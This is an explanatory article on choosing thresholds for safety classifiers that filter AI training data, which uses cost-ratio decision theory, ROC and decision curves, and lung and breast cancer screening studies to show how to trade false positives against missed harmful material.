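# Setting Thresholds for Safety Classifiers That Filter Training Data

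## How a training-data filter works and how its errors are counted

A training corpus is the material an AI model learns from. For a language model, it is mostly text copied from the public web, and for many current models it also includes images, audio and video. Developers usually filter this material before training. Some filters discard duplicates and spam. Safety filters discard material the developer doesn't want the model to learn from, such as technical detail about weapons, hateful text or sexual images of children. A safety filter sometimes discards harmless material and sometimes lets harmful material through. The developer sets a single number, the threshold, to reduce one kind of mistake while accepting more of the other.

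The training data for a large model is too big to filter by hand. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Those are the highest brackets on the form, so the true figures may be much larger. OpenAI says its measures for removing illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The summary gives no thresholds or error rates. The system card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, also describes safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content in the training data.

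### Why remove material before training

Instead of filtering, a developer could train on everything and then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to make it forget the dangerous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) say they preferred filtering because methods for making a trained model forget often leave the knowledge recoverable or damage other abilities.

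The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their learned parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps or fewer of further training can consistently undo the existing safeguards on such models. The paper also found that filtering has a limit, since models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A filter's mistakes also last, because restoring a wrongly removed document to the corpus does not change a model that has already finished training.

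### Score, compare, remove

A scorer gives each item a number for how likely it is to be harmful. The filter removes items that score above a threshold, which are called "flagged" or "positive", and keeps the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful items but also more harmless ones. Where to set it depends on how bad it is to keep a harmful item compared with removing a harmless one.

A threshold's effect depends on design choices such as how the filter handles long documents. Many documents are too long for a scorer to process at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split them into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Under that rule, a long textbook has many more chances of being removed than a short news item.

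Scorers come in roughly four kinds, and they differ enormously in price.

A keyword blocklist is the type of filter that takes the least compute. O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model extract terms from 15,231 biology papers on topics that could bear on biological weapons, which left 6,178 terms after checking. They treated a document as suspect if it contained two or more of these terms. The list includes obscure laboratory strains but also "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", so many harmless pages match. A blocklist also has a kind of threshold, which is the number or density of matches needed to flag a page. C4, a widely used web corpus, has an optional filter that discards whole documents based on a list of bad words. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for mobile phones, instead sets a minimum ratio of profane words for removal, so a page with one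 stray obscenity is kept.

A word-statistics classifier learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of neighbouring words tend to occur in harmful text. The standard tool is fastText, from Facebook's research laboratory. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. fastText ignores almost all word order beyond neighbouring pairs, so it can struggle to distinguish a page warning about a poison from a page explaining how to make it when the two share most of their vocabulary.

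A small language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples, processes words in context and can detect some of that difference. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, ModernBERT, on 198,184 labelled documents. The last option is a large general-purpose model, like those that run chatbots. It needs no special training, only a written description of what counts as harmful.

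Chen and colleagues compared scorers of all four kinds on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They rated most of the scorers by F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that falls when a scorer makes either kind of mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions, did best at 0.96. They used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which reached 0.94, because running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much.

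### What the best scorer would cost

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted a corpus with nothing in it above the level of an American elementary school. They calculated that using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge all 6.95 billion text samples in their source would cost about $46 million, or $0.0066 a sample. That price covers several sets of prompts per sample, but the cheapest set alone, at $0.0014 a sample, would still have cost nearly $10 million. The model they went on to train needed 100 hours on eight GPUs.

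*Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) compares the speed of two models for labelling 23.6 billion web pages by topic and quality. A model with 32 billion parameters labelled 1.4 pages a second on each GPU. A model with half a billion parameters, trained to imitate the larger one, labelled 70 pages a second, and its agreement with reference labels was less than 3% lower. The small model took about 90,000 GPU-hours to label all the pages. At its measured rate, the large model would have needed more than 4.5 million.

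The usual compromise now is to train a small classifier to imitate a large model's ratings. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a large model rated 460,000 web pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those ratings then scored 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 GPU-hours. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) used the same method for a Chinese corpus, scoring 1.5 billion samples in 9,700 GPU-hours. Both are quality filters, but the same trade-off in compute applies to safety filters.

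The other way to reduce computation is to run a lighter scorer before a heavier one. According to Li and colleagues, ModernBERT takes about 50 times as much computation to run as fastText, so they used fastText first to narrow the set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues used their blocklist as the first stage. It cleared 91.58% of about 410 million web documents by simple text lookup, and ModernBERT scored only the rest. Building and running the two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

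Adding a larger model as a second check does not always improve a filter. Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter that combined their small classifier with the large prompted model. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because their test documents, which an AI model had written, did not resemble real web pages closely enough. If so, the gap between 0.96 and 0.94 is weak evidence about which scorer would do better on a real corpus.

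### The four outcomes

Every item is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either removes it or keeps it.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | true positive | false positive |
| Not flagged, and kept | false negative | true negative |

The *base rate* is the share of items in the corpus that are truly harmful. *Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, which equals one minus the medical term specificity. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Recall and precision have the same numerator, the number of true positives, but recall divides it by the number of harmful items and precision divides it by the number of items removed.

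These terms swap meanings when a filter's designers treat the material they want to *keep* as the positive class. Li and colleagues call their school-level filter "precision-first", meaning that what it keeps is almost purely elementary material. If removal is counted as the positive outcome, the same filter has very high recall and a high false positive rate. On a test set of graded passages, it removed all of the too-advanced ones and about 65% of the suitable ones. That was a sensible tradeoff for their purpose, since they wanted a corpus with a sharp boundary.

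Precision follows from the other three quantities:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{recall}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

The numerator is the share of the corpus that is harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless and flagged, to give the total share the filter removes. In medicine, the same formula is called positive predictive value, and *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives it from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

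Take a filter with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it over a million documents.

| Base rate | Harmful documents | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Every row uses the same scorer and threshold. As the number of harmful documents falls, the number of harmless documents removed barely changes, because nearly the whole corpus is harmless in each case. In the bottom row, even a filter that caught all 100 harmful documents would have a precision of only 1%. A lower false positive rate would help more than better recall. For half of the removed documents to be harmful at a base rate of 0.01%, the filter could flag only about one harmless document in 10,500. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of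 cancer in the United States* suggests a much looser standard for cancer screening, a specificity of at least 98%, which allows up to one false alarm per 50 healthy people.

A filter with low precision can still leave most of the harmless documents in the corpus. In the bottom row, more than 99% of the removals are mistakes, but 99% of the harmless documents remain. Whether the missing 1% matters depends on what was in it. False positives are concentrated among the harmless documents that most resemble the target, which for a weapons filter means ordinary biology and chemistry.

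People find this arithmetic hard even when it is part of their job. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) quote an example from Germany's public health institute. A rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a precision of 2.0% when 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, and 81.6% when one in ten does. They gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The online survey was small, but its results agree with decades of earlier work. One common mistake is to confuse sensitivity, also called recall, with precision. Someone making this mistake about a filter with 95% recall would conclude that 95% of the removed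 documents were removed correctly.

### Test sets and real corpora

By the same arithmetic, a published precision figure can mislead if target documents are more common in the test set than in the real corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on about 30,000 labelled documents and measured 98% recall and 44% precision. But more than a third of those documents were on the target topics, a far higher share than in any web corpus. On the real corpus, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents. If recall was the same there, target material was about twelve times as common among the flagged documents as in the corpus overall, whatever the base rate. Precision would then reach 44% only if nearly 4% of all the web documents concerned the dual-use biology that the filter targeted. That seems very unlikely, so precision was probably lower, which is a good reason for the second stage.

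Precision on a real corpus is easy to check by reading a sample of what the filter removed. In one such audit, Chen and colleagues looked through flagged samples and found the weapons-related content they were after. Recall is harder to check because the missed items are scattered through everything the filter kept. In the bottom row of the table, five harmful documents remain among some 990,000, so a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 to find one. Developers therefore estimate recall on test sets, and the estimate is reliable only if the test documents resemble the web. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and they had a model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to widen the range.

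### Three targets, and a comparison from medicine

Safety filters mostly target three kinds of material. Hazardous knowledge is technical information that could help someone build a weapon, and much of it is closely related to legitimate science. Toxic or hateful text includes insults, threats and slurs, and the same word can be an attack from one writer and ordinary speech from another. Unsafe images include pornography, graphic violence and child sexual abuse material. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of open image datasets often lack the tools and expertise to filter out child sexual abuse material.

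Medical screening is a useful comparison because doctors give a cheap test to many people, few of whom have the disease. False positives and false negatives both do harm, and WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) warns that no test avoids these errors and that most of the people exposed to the harms have no cancer. The comparison is weakest after a positive result, because a screening patient then has a diagnostic examination that can overturn it, whereas a filter deletes the document unless its developer has built in a second stage.

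## How the costs of the two errors fix a threshold

Suppose a scorer gives a document a calibrated score of 0.05, meaning that one in twenty documents with that score is harmful. Keeping the document has a 5% chance of leaving harmful text in the corpus, while removing it has a 95% chance of discarding harmless text. Removal is the better choice only if keeping a harmful document is more than 19 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

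The general rule works the same way. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is harmful, $C_{FN}$ the cost of keeping a harmful item, and $C_{FP}$ the cost of removing a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Keeping the item then costs $p \times C_{FN}$ on average, and removing it costs $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$. The filter should remove the item when

$$p \times C_{FN} > (1-p) \times C_{FP}$$

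Adding $p \times C_{FP}$ to both sides gives $p \times (C_{FP} + C_{FN}) > C_{FP}$, so the threshold is

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

The units of cost cancel out, and the developer needs only the cost ratio $C_{FN}/C_{FP}$.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Document scored 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | kept |
| 10 | 0.091 | kept |
| 99 | 0.01 | removed |

At a ratio of 99, the filter removes documents scored 0.02, even though 98 in 100 of them are harmless. The filter's overall precision will be higher than 2%, because most removed documents score above the threshold, some far above it.

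The base rate does not appear in the formula because a calibrated score already accounts for it. When harmful material is rarer, the scores go down but the threshold stays the same.

Several fields arrived at this rule separately. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, take their cost model from a 1922 work by Angstrom. In machine learning, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the formula to Charles Elkan. In medicine, according to *Two Dimension Threshold Model*, the first version was a single threshold for deciding whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, then derived two thresholds for cases where a further test is available. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats at once above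 the upper one, and tests only in between, where the test is worth its risks. A two-stage data filter can likewise keep low-scoring documents, delete high-scoring ones and run a better scorer only on those in the middle.

In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, the psychologist John Swets (1992) argued more broadly for choosing thresholds deliberately, using HIV tests and inspections for flaws in aircraft as examples. He complained that in many important fields people did not appreciate even the idea of fitting the threshold to the situation.

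### The same rule on a ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every combination of errors that one scorer can produce, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. A very high threshold flags nothing, which puts the filter in the lower left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the filter up and to the right until it flags everything. The curve is usually steep at first, when most newly flagged items are harmful, and flattens later.

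Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with breast X-rays. At a stricter threshold, a radiologist might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. At a laxer one, the figures might be 95% and 50%. Moving to the laxer threshold raises recall by 15 points and the false positive rate by 30 points, a slope of one half.

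Whether the laxer threshold is better depends on the base rate. If one woman in ten has cancer, then among 1,000 women it finds 15 more cancers and causes 270 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer found. If one in a hundred has cancer, it causes 198 more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

The best threshold is at the point on the curve where

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1 - \text{base rate}}{\text{base rate}} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

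Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. It is equivalent to the rule for calibrated scores. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often harmful items get the score at that point than harmless ones do. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The threshold should be set where those odds equal $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, and rearranging gives the formula. In the full version by Swets and colleagues, each cost also includes the lost benefit of the correct decision, so the cost of removing a good textbook includes what the model would have gained from it.

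At a base rate of 0.1%, a developer who thinks a miss is 99 times worse than a false positive should set the threshold where the slope is about 10. Swets and colleagues say that thresholds observed in practice have slopes between about 5, which is strict, and 1/5, which is lenient. So even this developer should be stricter about flagging than most diagnosticians are. A slope of 5 would make sense at that base rate only if a miss were about 200 times worse than a false positive.

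### Net benefit and decision curves

Few developers could say whether their cost ratio is 20 or 50. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced for medical predictions, shows whether the difference matters. For a threshold $t$ and a sample of $n$ items, they calculate

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives. The fraction $t/(1-t)$ equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, and it converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

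The table compares two possible filters on 10,000 documents, of which 100 are harmful. The last two columns give the net benefit per 10,000 documents, so a value of 60 is as good as removing 60 harmful documents with no false positives.

| | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Net benefit, cost ratio 9 | Net benefit, cost ratio 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow filter | 80 | 180 | 60 | 76 |
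| Broad filter | 95 | 480 | 42 | 85 |
| Remove everything | 100 | 9,900 | −1,000 | −102 |

The broad filter removes 15 more harmful documents and 300 more harmless ones, so it is better whenever keeping a harmful document is more than 20 times as bad as removing a harmless one. The developer only has to decide whether the ratio is above or below 20.

A decision curve plots net benefit against $t$ over a range of plausible thresholds. The main example in Vickers and colleagues is prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues stop the plot at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. At that threshold, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, according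 to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. If one filter has the highest net benefit across the whole plausible range, people who disagree about the cost ratio can still agree on the filter.

### Cost ratios hidden in common habits

Many developers choose a threshold without ever discussing costs, but their method still implies a cost ratio.

Maximising accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, counts the two errors equally, which is a ratio of 1. So does flagging everything with a calibrated score above 0.5. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy is a poor guide for rare material, because at a base rate of 0.1% a filter that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate.

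Another habit is to maximise the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. This puts the filter where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, note that this matches the cost-based threshold when $t$ equals the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, maximising the index therefore amounts to treating a miss as 999 times worse than a false positive. In their heart-disease data from 4,658 people, the index gave a cutoff of 0.306. As doctors' own thresholds moved away from this value, the cutoff soon did worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

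The most common habit in data filtering is probably to maximise F1. Its formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times TP}{\text{items flagged} + \text{items truly harmful}}$$

Flagging one more item with calibrated score $s$ adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, $2s$ to the numerator. F1 rises only if $2s$ is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014).

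*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.941 for a document classifier that detects medical text. If that were the best achievable F1 and the scores were calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 would be 0.47, and a miss would count as only 1.1 times as bad as a false positive. With a best F1 of 0.5, the implied ratio would be 3, and with 0.2 it would be 9. So maximising F1 gives misses more weight when the scorer is worse, even though the material is just as dangerous. Lipton and colleagues show that if a scorer has no information, flagging everything maximises F1.

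The threshold that maximises F1 also depends on the base rate, so one chosen on a test set full of harmful documents does not maximise F1 on the web.

### Fixing one error in advance

Some developers set a limit on one error and minimise the other, rather than weighing the two against each other. Swets and colleagues describe a version in which the decision-maker sets the highest false positive rate they can tolerate, such as 10%, and then maximises recall.

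A removal budget limits how much the filter may delete. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, ranked web documents by medical content and removed the top ones until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. A budget makes experiments easy to compare, but it ignores the base rate. If only 5% of the tokens were on the target topic, at least three quarters of the text removed under a 20% budget would be off-topic. Flores and colleagues say quotas suit problems such as allocating intensive-care beds, where giving one patient a bed denies it to another. Filtering is different because deleting one document doesn't prevent the filter from deleting another. A developer with a budget can look up the calibrated score at the cut, $s$, and calculate the implied cost ratio as $(1-s)/s$. A ratio of 2 for weapons material probably means the budget is too small,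 because it treats keeping a dangerous document as only twice as bad as deleting a harmless one.

A minimum recall is the opposite constraint, and the clearest case for it is illegal material. Amazon scans images and videos from the public web for known child sexual abuse material before training its models. In 2025 it removed 1,098,047 files this way. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, so 99.6% were false positives. A company spokesperson, quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), said that Amazon used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. The tool used hash-matching rather than a classifier, but the tradeoff is the same.

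This is easy to defend as a rule for removal. Losing a million harmless files makes little difference to a corpus of billions, and no developer should want to keep some abuse images in order to save harmless files. But Amazon also reported every flagged file to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports, and later told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had retracted 1,093,671 of those reports. A false report does far more harm than a needless deletion, so the cost rule would set a much higher threshold for reporting than for removal. Swets and colleagues allow for this by suggesting several thresholds on one score, each for a different action.

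Even with illegal material, a developer can't avoid the tradeoff entirely. Only a filter that removes everything is certain to have 100% recall, so any developer who keeps some data has set a limit on how much legal material they will discard to avoid a miss.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost-based threshold works only with calibrated scores, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, and many classifiers produce scores that merely rank items. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten would leave its ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

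Data filters are especially prone to this because developers often train them on far more harmful examples than the web contains. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, so the prior odds were 1 to 1, and the scores are calibrated to that mix. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. In a corpus with a base rate of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the same document has odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A cost ratio of 99 gives a threshold of 0.01 on a calibrated score, which corresponds to 0.91 on the raw score. A developer who applied the 0.01 threshold to the raw score would delete a great deal of harmless text.

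This correction adjusts only for the base rate. It still assumes that harmless web pages look like the harmless training examples, but often they don't. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of classifiers that detect AI-written text, found that a low threshold for one classifier gave a false positive rate above 90% on a different dataset.

An alternative to the formula is to try every threshold on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total error cost. Flores and colleagues cite work showing that this amounts to recalibrating the scores. This method works well if the labelled data are a random sample of the corpus, but a random sample contains very few harmful documents unless it is huge. The labels also have to be right. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, filtering became substantially worse.

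A calibrated score also estimates only whether a document is on the target topic. Glarou and Jaggi describe such scores as a proxy for what the model will learn. A news report about a nerve agent may be on topic but teach nothing useful, while a harmless-looking chemistry paper may supply a missing step.

### When the cost of a miss is not constant

The rule assumes that $C_{FN}$ is the same for every missed document. This is reasonable for medical screening, because one patient's missed cancer doesn't make another patient's less serious. But a harmful document causes harm through the trained model, and what the model learns depends on what else remains in the corpus.

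Suppose 20 web pages explain the same dangerous step, and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one independently. It misses one page on average. If a model can learn the step from a single page, the filter fails to prevent this 64% of the time. If the model needs at least five copies, the filter fails about 0.3% of the time, and lowering recall to 90% raises that only to about 4%. These figures assume independence, but near-copies get similar scores, so a real filter tends to catch or miss them together. Repetition also makes false positives less harmful. Deleting one of a thousand pages on photosynthesis removes little information from the corpus, but deleting most of its pages on virology may remove a great deal.

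The dose-response curve sums up these effects by showing how a model's harmful output or knowledge changes with the share of harmful data left in training. Here are two invented curves, both with harm set to 100 for an unfiltered corpus.

| Harmful data left | Harm if the curve rises fast, then flattens | Harm if the curve starts flat, then steepens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 95 | 25 |
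| 20% | 84 | 4 |
| 10% | 70 | 1 |
| 5% | 53 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

(With $u$ as the share left, the formulas are $105u/(u + 0.05)$ and $100u^2$.)

On the first curve, removing the first half of the harmful data barely reduces the harm, while removing the last tenth eliminates 70% of the harm. On the second curve, removing the first half reduces the harm most, and removing the last tenth reduces it very little.

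Suppose the average harmful document does as much damage as losing 20 harmless ones. If harm rose in a straight line, the cost ratio would be 20 everywhere and the threshold would be 0.048. With 5% of the harmful data left, the first curve is about five times as steep as that line, so each further miss is about 105 times as bad as a false positive and the threshold should be just under 0.01. The second curve is only a tenth as steep as the line at that point, so the cost ratio is 2 and the threshold should be 0.33. The total harm from the unfiltered corpus is the same for both curves.

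With all the harmful data still in place, the first curve is so flat that removing a harmful document seems to be worth losing only about one harmless document. A developer who considers one small step at a time might therefore decide against lowering the threshold and never reach the steep part of the curve. A moderate filter can even be worse than none, since it deletes plenty of harmless text and leaves 84% or 95% of the harm. The developer has to compare the total cost at several thresholds, including no filter at all. If the scorer can't remove nearly all the harmful data without ruining the corpus, another safeguard may be a better use of effort.

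Experiments by Glarou and Jaggi give slight evidence for the first shape. Their largest model had about a billion parameters and trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. After filtering, it needed only about 100,000 tokens of further training on medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This suggests that a small amount of data can have a large effect. But those tokens were not mixed with other data and came at the end of training, and some of the improvement may have come from learning how medical papers are written rather than from learning medicine. A better test is to train several models from scratch with different amounts of harmful data, as researchers have done for image generators.

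## Lung and breast screening: what moving the recall threshold does

To use the cost rule, a developer needs to know how many false positives a lower threshold adds for each extra true positive. The developer of a data filter rarely finds out what the filter missed, but cancer screening has good data on this trade-off because researchers can follow everyone a programme screened and learn later who had cancer.

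### A larger cut-off for lung nodules

The National Lung Screening Trial enrolled 53,454 current and former heavy smokers at 33 American medical centres and offered each three yearly screens. Half had low-dose CT, which uses X-rays to build detailed cross-sectional images of the lungs, and half had an ordinary chest X-ray. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011) reports 356 deaths from lung cancer in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group, a reduction of 20%. CT screening prevented about one death from lung cancer for every 320 people screened.

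The trial's radiologists called a CT scan positive if it showed a nodule (a small spot on the lung) that was at least 4 mm across and had no calcium in it. 24.2% of scans were positive, and 96.4% of those positives were false. Harmless lymph nodes or small patches of old inflammation probably caused most of the false positives. Over the three rounds, 39% of the CT group had at least one positive result.

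Some of those false positives came from using a better test. CT produced 12,733 more false positives than X-rays did, but 370 more cancers were diagnosed after a positive screen, which is about 34 extra false positives for each extra cancer found.

The American College of Radiology later published stricter rules for reading these scans, called Lung-RADS. AuntMinnie's *Lung-RADS cuts false positives in CT lung screening* (2015) explains that the rules raise the size cut-off for a positive result on a first scan to 6 mm, and measure a nodule by the average of its length and width instead of its longest diameter. For nonsolid nodules, which look like a faint haze, the cut-off is 20 mm. On later scans, a nodule that was already there counts as positive only if it has grown.

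In *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015) applied the new rules to the trial's old scans, so they could compare the new and original rules on the same people.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan, 4 mm rule | 93.5% | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| First scan, Lung-RADS | 84.9% | 12.8% | 6.9% |
| Later scans, 4 mm rule | 93.8% | 21.8% | 3.5% |
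| Later scans, Lung-RADS | 78.6% | 5.3% | 11% |

The 4 mm rule caught 649 cancers. Lung-RADS would have missed 86 of them, 25 at the first scan and 61 later, according to CancerNetwork's *Lung-RADS Reduces False Positives, Sensitivity of Lung Screening* (2015).

About 26,200 of the people who had a first scan did not have cancer. The 4 mm rule wrongly flagged 26.6% of them and Lung-RADS 12.8%. The 4 mm rule therefore caused about 3,600 more false alarms, or 144 for each of the 25 extra cancers it found. On the later scans it caused about 8,000 extra false alarms and found 61 extra cancers, or 131 false alarms for each extra cancer.

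These ratios are far worse than the precision column suggests. A precision of 3.8% means about 25 false alarms per cancer, but that average includes large nodules that both rules flag. Among people flagged only by the 4 mm rule at a first scan, about one in 145 has cancer. Likewise, a developer considering a lower filter threshold should read a sample of the documents that score between the old threshold and the new one, because the precision of everything removed will make the change look better than it is.

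Across all the scans, the ratio is about 135, so by the cost rule the 4 mm cut-off is the better choice only if missing a cancer at one scan is more than 135 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may not be that bad, even though the disease kills most of its patients, because a cancer missed one year may still be treatable when the next scan finds it. Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that the cancers Lung-RADS missed looked slow-growing or minimally invasive. 2 Minute Medicine reported that patients with these cancers did not have significantly worse survival than the others.

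The survival result doesn't show what would have happened to these 86 patients after another year's wait, because doctors in the trial used the 4 mm rule and so had already found the cancers and could treat them. Pinsky and colleagues called the effect on deaths unknown. In practice, radiologists might also miss fewer cancers than in the reanalysis because, as Pinsky told AuntMinnie, someone who finds a 5 mm nodule suspicious may round it up to 6 mm.

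### Breast screening in different countries

In breast screening, the usual measure of how readily radiologists flag an X-ray is the share of women they call back for more tests. Radiologists call this the recall rate, but "callback rate" is clearer here because "recall" can also mean sensitivity.

American radiologists call back far more women than European ones do. A comparison of 5.5 million mammograms (breast X-rays) by UCSF radiologist Rebecca Smith-Bindman found that American programmes called women back twice as often as the British one and did two to three times as many open surgical biopsies, yet detected cancer at about the same rate (UCSF, 2003). For women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram, Tanner's CBS News report on the same study gives callback rates of 14.4% in a large American programme and 7.6% in Britain.

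The gap with Denmark is even wider. A study by von Euler-Chelpin (2015) covered nearly 2.9 million American screens and two Danish programmes, with one year of follow-up.

| First screen | Callback rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.6% | 91.8% |
| Copenhagen | 4.3% | 90.5% |
| Funen | 3.1% | 92.5% |

Compared with Copenhagen, the American programmes called back 133 more women per 1,000 and had a sensitivity 1.3 points higher. In Smith-Bindman's data, about 5 in every 1,000 mammograms were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year (calculated from the 27,612 cases reported in Scientific American's *Doctors Conduct More Breast Cancer Tests But Don't Detect More Cancer*). At that base rate, there would be about 2,000 extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected. But the difference in sensitivity is small enough to be due to chance, and compared with Funen, the American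 programmes called back more women and found no extra cancers.

The threshold still matters, even though the American radiologists had a much higher false positive rate than the Danish ones without noticeably better sensitivity. If both groups had been on the same ROC curve, the Americans' sensitivity would have been noticeably better, so they were probably on a worse curve, because of differences in training, organisation or the women they screened. Smith-Bindman pointed out that Britain trains its specialists in what to call back and what to leave alone, and puts doctors who fall below a minimum standard under extra scrutiny.

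Comparisons within one country hold more of these things constant, and there the threshold does seem to matter. Elizabeth Burnside, Stephen Duffy and their colleagues looked at more than 5 million screens in the British programme and found that lower callback rates went with more interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* quotes Burnside saying that a minimum callback rate would be a reasonable goal. Britain already calls back relatively few women, so it is probably on the steep part of its curve, where a stricter threshold misses many cancers for each false alarm it avoids.

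The share of callbacks that find cancer also depends on age, because cancer is more common in older people. In the lung trial, according to *National lung screening trial findings by age* (2014), participants aged 65 or over had more false positives than younger ones, but their positive results were more often correct. The same pattern applies to breast screening. A programme with 74% sensitivity and a 1.5% false positive rate, both typical of Sweden, would cause about seven false alarms for each cancer it finds in an age group where 3 women in 1,000 have cancer, but about two where 10 in 1,000 do.

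### Double reading and arbitration

European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. Suppose each alone would catch 70% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and that their mistakes are independent. Calling back every woman whom either reader flags would catch 91% of cancers, but the false positive rate would nearly double, to 9.75%. In practice the gain in detection is smaller, because two readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers. To limit false positives, programmes send disputed or difficult cases to a third reader (arbitration) or have two radiologists discuss the images and decide together (a consensus meeting).

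Among 52,872 women who had standard double reading in a recent Swedish trial, radiologists sent 1,958 cases to a consensus meeting but called back only 1,027 women. At least 931 women whose images had raised a doubt were therefore not called back for further tests.

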